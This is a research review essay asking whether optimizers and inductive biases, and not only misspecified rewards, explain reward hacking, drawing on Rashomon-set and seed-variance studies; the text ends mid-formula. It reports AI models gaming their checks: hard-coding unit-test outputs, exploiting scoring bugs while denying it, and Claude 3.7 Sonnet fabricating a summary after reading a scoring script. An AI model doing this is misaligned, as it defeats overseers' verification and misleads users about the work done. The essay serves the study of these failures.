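# Do learning algorithms choose among equally good policies in ways that cause gaming?

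## What gaming is, and when the objective leaves the choice open

Machine learning produces a program by search. An engineer picks a form of program with many adjustable numbers, usually a neural network, and a computer adjusts those numbers (the network's *weights*) until the program scores well on some measure. The result is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the system observes into actions or answers, such as steering a boat in a video game or writing code on request. The *objective* is the measure as the computer actually calculates it, including any bugs, regardless of what the engineers intended. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is usually the average of a *reward*, a number the system receives for what it does. A *training run* is the whole process, from starting weights to final policy.

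A policy *games* its objective when it scores well without doing what the designers intended. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function. Gaming is also called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming".

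Two cases from robotics and games have become standard. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face after the arm let go. Lifting and placing the block is hard, so the arm flipped it upside down, which put its bottom face on top. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course and earn nothing directly for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

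Most of the recent cases involve language models that write code. Developers often reward such a model when its code passes a set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. An automatic check like this is called a *verifier*. A model can satisfy it by *hard-coding*, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 defines as writing solutions that directly output the expected values. A *hack* is a single rewarded answer that fails the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues coding agents whose programs branch on the names of test files, on sample inputs or on expected strings. The strongest models, at least, do not seem to do this because they misunderstand the task. The evaluation group METR caught several of them exploiting bugs in its scoring code, and its report *Recent Frontier Models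 Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows the same models disavowing cheating when asked about it.

Most accounts attribute gaming to an objective that fails to capture what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues attribute it to "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and traces the failures among them to loosely specified rewards or to constraints that the environment did not enforce.

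That explanation is complete only if the gaming policy meets the designers' objective better than any other policy does. Often many policies meet it equally well, and then something besides the objective must determine which one the run ends with. Krakovna and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the algorithm can matter. They note that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, so the poorer one ends up closer to what the designers intended.

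### How rarely a reward is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the objective's share of the problem its first formal treatment. They assume a true reward, which captures what the designers want, and a proxy, which the computer calculates. The value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it earns on average, usually with a discount on rewards that come later. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

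$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score but makes the behaviour worse. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic. Cleaning the attic then has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 2, so the rewards are hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

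The proviso matters because the rewards are hackable if the robot can act at random: one policy can then have a higher proxy value than another but a lower true value. Under the attic-and-bedroom proxy, a policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. A policy that cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a proxy value of 0.4 and a true value of 1.4.

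The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes this general. If a set of policies has volume, meaning that it contains every small variation on some policy (an open set, in mathematical terms), then two rewards are unhackable on it only when one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or when the two are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order. The proof rests on the fact that value is linear. Count how often a policy takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with the usual discount, and call the count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$. Then

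$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

so each reward amounts to a direction in the space of visit counts, and value rises along it. Between any two rewards that do not point the same way there is a direction in which one value rises and the other falls. A set with volume has room for a small step in that direction, and the step yields the hackable pair.

The set of all randomized policies has volume, and so does the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best score. Considering only policies that a competent algorithm would reach therefore does not avoid the problem. On any finite set, however, some non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy exists, provided the visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to the original statement.

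So nearly every proxy leaves room for gaming. The theorem does not show whether a training run will result in gaming, because Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that training takes. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises the same point as an objection, arguing that we cannot tell whether the policy that training produces does good or harm just from knowing that two rewards are hackable.

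The definition can also be too permissive, because it requires a strict difference in both values and so treats a tie as safe. For example, the earlier robot that cannot randomize might have a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning those two rooms scores 2, and so does cleaning all three, but the true values are 2 and 3. This proxy is unhackable under the definition, yet a robot can get the maximum proxy score without ever entering the kitchen.

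A different definition has the same problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a proxy misspecified if the policy that is best under the proxy earns less true reward than the truly best policy. When several policies tie for best under the proxy, whether it counts as misspecified depends on which of them is used, and in practice that is determined by the training run.

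### Gaming that pays, ties or costs

Everything therefore turns on how the gaming policy's score compares with that of the intended one.

Gaming sometimes scores higher than the intended behavior. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon earned more than any normal completion of the course could, so even a flawless optimizer would circle. The objective alone can be to blame for gaming only in cases like this.

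*Gaming ties* when the scores are equal. Verifiers produce ties wholesale, as the set-up of Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, makes plain. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training against a verifier.) Their verifier gives 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest, and it accepts all correct answers and some hacks. The objective is then the probability of acceptance,

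$$J = p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{hack}},$$

and only the sum counts. Move probability from correct answers to hacks while the sum stays put, and the objective does not change. What changes is the *hacked share*, $p_{\text{hack}}/(p_{\text{correct}}+p_{\text{hack}})$, the fraction of rewarded answers that are hacks.

*Gaming costs* when it scores lower, and a run may learn it all the same. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, produced an example small enough to check by hand. An agent on a five-by-five grid earns 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 for each step before the last. Two pits, the nearest four steps away, end the episode. They normally carry a penalty of 10, and Jueng changed that to a reward of 5. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the two routes are worth

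$$\text{goal: } 0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) = 6.38,$$
$$\text{pit: } 0.95^3 \times 5 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) = 4.00.$$

Reaching the goal is clearly better than walking into the pit under the reward as written, but all ten runs, which differed only in their random *seed*, learned to walk into the pit. The pit is nearer and ends the episode, so the agent had little chance to discover what lay further on. Jueng at first misread this as reward hacking but now calls it a failure of exploration. Whatever the label, the reward cannot be the cause, because it ranks the goal first.

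When Jueng raised the pit's reward to 20, the pit route became worth 16.86, and again all ten runs took it. Gaming earns more than the alternative once the pit's reward exceeds 7.774. An observer who saw only the two trained agents could not tell the two cases apart. Jueng told them apart by having a computer work out the best policy exactly, which is possible on 25 squares but which nobody can do for a large language model.

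The three relations can easily mix in coding tasks. One example has 100 tasks with visible tests, meaning the model can read their inputs and expected outputs. Each task earns 1 point if its visible tests pass, and a hard-coded answer always passes them. One model can solve all 100 tasks honestly, and another can solve only 80. In half of the table, a detector also deducts half a point for each hard-coded answer.

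| Tasks the model can solve | Penalty per hard-coded answer | Score with no hard-coding | Score if it hard-codes only what it cannot solve | Score if it hard-codes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | none | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 50 |

For the stronger model, hard-coding scores the same as an honest answer without a penalty and lower with one. For the weaker model without a penalty, hard-coding the 20 unsolved tasks adds 20 points, while on the other 80 it scores the same as an honest answer. The model can therefore get the full score by hard-coding anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent of the tasks. If a run ends at 60 per cent, the objective explains 20 of those percentage points and something else must explain the other 40. The last row shows why a small penalty is not enough. It makes hard-coding lower the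 score on tasks the model could have solved, but hard-coding still raises the score on tasks the model can't solve. Only a penalty of at least one full point would remove that gain.

Like the stuck model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote code to fit particular tests, typically after several failed attempts at a general solution, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. If models hard-code because it earns more reward, we would expect them to do it in such cases. Hard-coding on tasks that a model can solve would need another explanation.

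*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a monitor that reads each solution along with both the visible tests and a hidden set, and flags code that copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers. The count of hacks covers only solutions that pass the visible tests, since a solution that fails them has gained nothing. Failing the hidden tests isn't enough to make a solution a hack, because a genuine attempt with a bug can fail them too.

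The table also shows that under the same reward, gaming can score the same as not gaming for one model and higher for another. The difference depends on which policies each model can reach, just as hackability is relative to a set of policies. A model's starting weights largely determine what it can solve, which raises the question of what counts as part of "the algorithm".

In the narrow sense, the algorithm is the update rule, the optimizer that applies it, the exploration, the batch size (how many examples go into one update) and the step size. In the broad sense, it also includes the network's architecture, the starting weights, the order of the data and the seed. An experiment in which two seeds end with different hacked shares shows an effect of the algorithm only in the broad sense, and gives an engineer no reason to change the optimizer. The tests and the training environment are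 part of the objective. Krakovna and colleagues similarly count the choice of environment as part of the task specification.

A training procedure's *inductive bias* is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. There are often many such solutions, and statisticians call the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best a Rashomon set.

### A two-way test for blame

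Nobody can compute the best policy for a large model, so the evidence has to come from two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers keep the reward fixed, change the optimizer, the exploration or the starting weights, and measure the hacked share each time. If the share changes, the algorithm contributes to gaming. In the second, they keep the training fixed and change the reward, for example by adding hidden tests or a penalty. A change in the hacked share then means that the objective contributes.

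In the first experiment, a difference in gaming is much better evidence that the algorithm is choosing among equally good policies if the optimizers reach the same score. Suppose one optimizer ends with a score of 100 and many hacks, and another with a score of 85 and few. For the weaker model in the table, this may mean only that the second optimizer has made less progress and would find the same exploits with further training.

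It is tempting to turn the results into percentages of blame. Write $h(r,a)$ for the hacked share under reward $r$ and algorithm $a$, with $r_1, a_1$ for the run that gamed and $r_0, a_0$ for the alternatives. Replacing the algorithm alone removes $h(r_1,a_1)-h(r_1,a_0)$. Replacing the reward alone removes $h(r_1,a_1)-h(r_0,a_1)$. Add these up, subtract what replacing both removes, and the remainder is

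$$h(r_1,a_1) - h(r_1,a_0) - h(r_0,a_1) + h(r_0,a_0).$$

This quantity is the interaction between reward and algorithm. The shares add up to the whole only when it is zero.

Hacking probably can't be divided into one share caused by the lack of a penalty and another caused by the starting weights. The model that can solve all 100 tasks might start training with an occasional habit of hard-coding, or with none. If training reinforces only what the model tries, the version without the habit won't learn to hard-code. Under a stiff penalty, neither version will. If the version with the habit trains without a penalty and ends with a hacked share of 60 per cent, then either a penalty or starting weights without the habit would have prevented all 60 points. Each factor therefore accounts for all of the hacking, and their shares sum to 200 per cent.

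Epidemiologists have known for decades that the cases attributed to each cause of a disease can add up to more than the total. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease, 21 of which need both smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking alone prevents 30 cases and removing asbestos alone prevents 25. The sum is 55 because the 21 cases that need both are counted twice. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain that the strength of a cause depends on how common its complementary causes are. Similarly, an optimizer's measured effect on gaming depends on the rewards in the experiment. If it is tested only against verifiers without loopholes, the measured effect will be zero.

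Jueng's grid behaves this way. With the pits at their usual penalty, agents learned the best route at every exploration rate Jueng tried, from 5 per cent random moves to 100, so exploration made no lasting difference. With the pit at 5, the best policy was the same, but on Jueng's diagnosis exploration determined whether agents learned it. Jueng based that diagnosis on the calculated optimum and did not rerun the case with wider exploration. There is therefore no single answer to what fraction of the pit-diving is the algorithm's fault, but there is one to whether more exploration would have prevented it under this reward.

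### Gaming in training and differences that appear later

Honest and hard-coded programs earn the same reward, but anyone who reads the code during training can tell them apart. Two policies may also give the same answers on every training case and differ only in a situation that training never presented. Inspecting their training answers would not distinguish them, and at that stage neither has gamed anything. The general term for this is *underspecification*, which means that training and testing don't settle how a model will behave in use. In one form of it, goal misgeneralisation, the policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings.

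The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because people call both "reward hacking". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues distinguish them and study gaming at deployment. In one of their tests, a model must complete a set of tasks stored in text files, one of which is empty. The model knows that the check only tests whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the empty file, read the scoring script and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The test did not update the model's weights, so the check cannot have taught it to do this. The disposition came from earlier training on other tasks with other rewards.

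In four pairs of open models, the same researchers found that the version with additional reinforcement learning gamed 32 to 170 per cent more often than its predecessor. The additional training changed the rewards, data and updates together, so the comparison suggests that the training as a whole increased gaming but can't separate their effects. Neither half of the two-way test has yet been run on these models.

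## Audits of models that fit equally well and disagree

Statisticians knew that different models can fit the same data about equally well long before language models were trained against unit tests. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named the problem after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. These equations differ on which variables matter, and comparing their errors cannot show which equation is right.

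Neural networks behave the same way. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. The objective was the same in every run, so the starting weights must have determined which solution each run reached.

### Measuring the disagreement

Let $\hat R(h)$ be the share of training cases that a model $h$ gets wrong, and let the baseline $h_0$ be the model with the lowest error in some family $\mathcal H$, such as all linear classifiers. The Rashomon set for a margin $\epsilon$ is then

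$$S_\epsilon(h_0)=\{h\in\mathcal H:\hat R(h)-\hat R(h_0)\le\epsilon\}.$$

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of how much the models in this set disagree. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share on which any single competing model does. For $n$ cases $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

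$$\alpha_\epsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{h\in S_\epsilon(h_0)}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)],\qquad
\delta_\epsilon=\max_{h\in S_\epsilon(h_0)}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)],$$

where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they match. The formulas differ only in where the maximum stands. Ambiguity allows a different competitor for each case, and discrepancy uses one competitor for all of them.

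Their example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. The points at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are positive and the rest are negative, so no straight line separates the two classes. A linear classifier can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers do this, each wrong at a different corner, so all four are 75 per cent accurate. Any two of them disagree only at the two corners where one of them is wrong. Those corners hold 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. Whichever classifier is the baseline, at least one of the others disagrees with it at each corner, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent.

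The amount of disagreement has a ceiling. When there are only two possible answers, two models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong about it. The disagreements therefore cannot outnumber the two models' errors added together, which gives

$$\delta_\epsilon\le 2\hat R(h_0)+\epsilon.$$

The square reaches this ceiling, since twice 25 per cent is 50. If a classifier makes no training errors, any equally good classifier must agree with it on all the training data.

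As classifiers become more accurate, equally accurate ones have less room to disagree. The same doesn't hold for coding models scored by a verifier, because a verifier accepts more than one answer to the same task. A program that solves the task and one that hard-codes the expected outputs can still get the same high score.

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about people in the American criminal justice system, where the models predict outcomes such as rearrest. With a margin of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. On a well-known dataset from the COMPAS risk tool, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent, so replacing the best linear model with one that is one percentage point less accurate could change the prediction for about one person in six. When the researchers added a second criterion, the smallest gap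 in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, 102 competing models were still within 1 per cent of the best.

They got these figures by searching the whole Rashomon set. For each person, a solver found the most accurate linear classifier that reversed that person's prediction, and they counted the people for whom this classifier fell within the margin. They also tried a method that needs less computation, fitting 1,100 models with standard software and varying only the penalties on large coefficients. On the COMPAS data, this gave an ambiguity of 10 per cent instead of 44, and a discrepancy of 7 per cent instead of 17.

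The figure of 44 is what the objective permits, while 10 is what one family of training procedures produced. The difference matters for gaming because a gaming policy can likewise belong to the Rashomon set without any realistic training run reaching it.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls listing every model that fits equally well generally intractable. But sampling can do better than the 1,100 models suggest. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models closely approximated the ambiguity of a set of about 2 million, provided that both the training data and the models' parameters varied. For large neural networks, sampling means training the same system several times and comparing the results.

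### Changing only the seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest audit of this kind. It distinguishes two reasons why a model with a good test score may fail in use. In a *structural* failure, the best possible score requires a misleading cue. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink reflected the doctors' judgement, a model that ignored it would have been less accurate on the training data. Under *underspecification*, a model that ignores the misleading cue scores just as well, but the training procedure has no basis for selecting it. Structural failure corresponds to gaming that raises the score, while underspecification corresponds to gaming that scores the same as not gaming.

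To distinguish structural failures from underspecification, they repeat the training with small changes, usually just a new seed. All the runs should share a structural failure, but some should fail more than others if the system is underspecified.

In a simulated epidemic, models that fit early case counts equally well can forecast very different peaks. Suppose each infected person passes the disease on at a rate of $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. At the peak, about 30 per cent of the population would be infected with the first disease and under 5 per cent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model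 to early cases, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ they used for the fitting.

They then retrained several systems of the kind that companies and hospitals use.

| System | What differed between runs | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 image classifier, 50 runs | Seed | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
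| BiT image classifier, 30 runs | Seed and type of random starting weights in fine-tuning | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT language model matching pronouns to nouns, 100 runs | Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
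| Predictor of acute kidney injury, 15 runs | Seed and type of recurrent unit | Precision-recall score of 34.6 to 36.6 | Lower and more widely spread scores after changes to the time of day and the choice of blood tests |

Scores on the ordinary test were a poor guide to behaviour under stress. For the pronoun task, the rank correlation between a run's accuracy and its reliance on gender was 0.08, so choosing the most accurate run would do little to avoid stereotypes. The evidence from medical images was more mixed. Ten eye-disease classifiers differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. The differences between ten skin-condition classifiers clearly exceeded sampling noise for only one of the four skin types examined.

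The kidney predictor also suggests a second way to recognize a tie. Some of its runs relied heavily on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys. In a preliminary test, the researchers removed the time stamps from the data and retrained the model, which scored as well as before. If a model can score as well without an unwanted cue, the objective does not require that cue. The same reasoning would apply to a coding model whose reward stays the same after its developers rule out hard-coding.

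Some of the spread between seeds is noise from a limited test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split its test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so their lead on the first half was luck. Jordan then trained 1,000 larger classifiers on ImageNet photographs. With test-set noise removed, their accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Real differences between seeds thus appeared mainly where the test data differed from the training data, which supports D'Amour's reading.

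Whether a seed that does well on one test set does well on another also depends on the task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) concerns proofs that tiny changes to an image cannot alter a model's answer. The correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 0.97 for handwritten digits but as low as 0.31 for images of frost on Mars.

### One hundred copies of BERT

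The seed experiment closest to gaming is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the training data, the first sentence tends to imply the second when the two have many words in common, so a model can do well with the shortcut of looking for shared words and largely ignoring grammar.

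"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" describes 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. The copies were then tested on sentences where the shortcut of relying on shared words fails. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

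The runs seem to have learned distinct solutions, rather than the same one to different degrees. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that used grammar and the runs that relied on shared words occupy separate *basins*, which are regions of weights with low error. Moving from one basin to another means passing through weights with higher error, so further training in small steps would probably not turn a run that had settled on the shortcut into one that used grammar.

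McCoy and his colleagues suspected that the spread would be wider if the pretraining varied too. D'Amour's group tested this with five separately pretrained copies of BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. The pretraining seed systematically affected how the fine-tuned models handled misleading sentences, although ordinary accuracy stayed within about one point.

### Later language models

These BERT results date from 2019 and 2020, and the largest model had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Later work suggests that chance matters less in larger models, at least for predicting ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in seed. The predictions at first grew closer, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again.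 Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions of rare words and content words converged less reliably than those of common words and function words.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found similar stability in grammar. The researchers trained models with three seeds and tested whether they assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. They converted accuracy to a learning score from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the best and worst seeds. Across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up, the median gap was 0.02, and nine in ten were no larger than 0.16. The score compresses differences below chance, which makes the seeds look slightly more alike than they are. But BERT's range from 0 to 66 per cent would still be about 0.33 on this scale, roughly twice 0.16.

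Seeds can still affect behaviour that the training data does not address. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each of several models five times on the same data with different seeds, then scored how harmful the answers were. The largest gap was in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Although scores varied by seed, fine-tuning as a whole moved the models in one direction, and longer fine-tuning never made any of the four models safer.

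None of these studies measured hacking, and evidence about larger models is scarce. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that researchers rarely compare seeds in large models because fine-tuning them is expensive.

### Policies that act identically

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one answer per case. A policy takes a series of actions, and each action affects the situations the policy faces next. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extended the idea to policies, using a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel.

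They computed an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks with different seeds to imitate it. They then compared the networks using a model checker, a program that works out exactly which states a policy can reach and with what probability. In ordinary testing, two different policies can look alike by chance, and a model checker avoids this problem. The checker sorted the networks into ten groups, each made up of networks that behaved identically. The 82 networks in the largest group were all certain to complete the five jobs.

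Within that group, the researchers estimated how strongly each input influenced each network's choices. Fuel ranked as the second most important input for some networks, while the taxi's position ranked higher for others. These differences are weak evidence that the networks reason differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that different rankings do not conclusively establish that two models work by different mechanisms.

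Lengthening the task gave better evidence. Gross and his colleagues took five networks that behaved identically on five jobs and tested them on more. With seven jobs, the networks succeeded 0, 0, 18, 94 and 100 per cent of the time. With nine, all five always failed. Nobody could have predicted the differences at seven jobs from the networks' behaviour on five.

This is a clear example of a difference that appears only later, but it is weak evidence about gaming. The networks learned by imitation, so they had no reward to exploit. A taxi that fails at the seventh job is incompetent, and nothing suggests that it pursues a score by unintended means. Requiring identical behaviour also excludes ties between honest and hard-coded programs, since their code differs.

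### Why disagreement has no direction

Researchers can define multiplicity for any property of a model, including gaming. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and proposed a general definition. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they are close on every chosen measure of performance but far apart on some other measure. If performance means reward and the other measure is the hacked share, an honest policy and a gaming policy with equal rewards meet the definition. (A learned reward model can exhibit multiplicity too, but that is a fault in the objective.)

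The definition is symmetric. If an honest model and a gaming model differ by 40 points in hacked share, the gap is the same whichever one training produces. Ambiguity and discrepancy also depend only on whether predictions differ. They can show that a gaming model can score as well as an honest one, but not that training tends to produce the gaming model.

Suppose engineers train two batches of 100 coding models on 100 tasks, and every model earns full reward. In one batch, half the models hard-code every task and half hard-code none. In the other batch, all the models hard-code the same 90 tasks. An audit would find wide disagreement in the first batch, where the models hard-code 50 per cent of tasks on average, and none in the second, where they hard-code 90 per cent.

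Agreement between runs does not prove that the objective is at fault. D'Amour's test attributes a failure to the structure of the problem when all the runs share it, but an optimizer that broke every tie the same way would also produce a shared failure. The BERT experiment may be an example. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, yet none of the 100 runs got more than 4 per cent of such examples right. The seed hardly mattered, but this consistency does not show whether the training data, the pretrained weights or the optimizer was responsible.

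Ganesh and colleagues sort the developer decisions that produce multiplicity into *intentional* choices, made for a known effect; *conventional* choices, made out of habit or convenience; and *arbitrary* choices, whose effect is unknown until the model has been trained. Most real decisions are a mixture. A random seed is an arbitrary choice, and different seeds produce varied results. A popular optimizer or a widely shared pretrained model is often a conventional choice, and such choices make different developers' systems alike. If a standard optimizer favoured hard-coding, every laboratory that used it would see more hard-coding, and comparing seeds would not reveal the cause.

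Making models agree would not solve the problem of gaming. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) reduces disagreement by correcting unusual labels, repairing local errors with validation data and reconciling pairs of models, while keeping accuracy competitive. These repairs depend on mostly correct labels. If the labels come from a verifier that accepts hacks, the models could just as well come to agree on the hacks.

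Researchers have to look at the average as well as the spread to see whether models lean in one direction. In the BERT experiment, the averages lean towards the shortcuts. McCoy's team tested three shortcuts, and across the 100 runs mean accuracy was 28, 5 and 13 per cent where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, against 96 to 99 per cent where they gave the right one. Reliance on shared words may even have slightly lowered accuracy on the ordinary test, since some of the sentence pairs that all 100 runs got wrong share many words although the first sentence does not imply the second.

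That is evidence that the training as a whole leans one way. All 100 runs used the same optimizer, training examples and pretrained weights, so the result does not show how much of the lean comes from the optimizer's inductive bias. Separating the effects of these three factors would require training another batch with one of them changed and comparing the averages.

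## Which solutions gradient training favours among those that fit

For the simplest models, algebra can show which solutions an optimizer favours, without the need to train and compare many copies. The setting is *supervised learning*, in which every training input comes with the correct answer, its *label*. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. If some choice of weights classifies every training input correctly, the data is *separable*. The boundary between the two groups can then always tilt slightly without touching a point, so infinitely many other choices of weights also make no training errors.

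In practice, training minimizes a smoother loss, usually the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,(w\cdot x)$ is the classifier's total for the input $x$ multiplied by its label $y$. This loss keeps falling as $m$ grows and never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after the classifier classifies every training example correctly. The classifier's answers depend only on the direction of the weights, so doubling every weight doesn't change any answer.

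Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this direction for gradient descent, the basic optimizer. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss for each weight (the list of slopes is the *gradient*) and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n\,(w\cdot x_n)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } n.$$

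The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$, so the direction of the weights approaches that of $\hat w$. The vector $\hat w$ defines the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training input.

This happens because an example's effect on the weights shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is large. An input with $m=10$ has about 150 times the effect of one with $m=15$. Eventually only the inputs nearest the boundary have much influence, and their updates produce the maximum-margin weights.

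The theorem holds for every separable dataset, any starting weights and any small enough step size. Runs that differed only in their seed would therefore all approach the same classifier. The loss has no margin term, so this choice comes from the update rule. After $t$ steps, the error in direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$ while the loss falls like $1/t$, so a run that stops at a tiny loss may still be some way from the limit.

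Other optimizers maximize other margins. In general, the margin is

$$\max_{\|w\|\le 1}\ \min_n\ y_n\,(w\cdot x_n),$$

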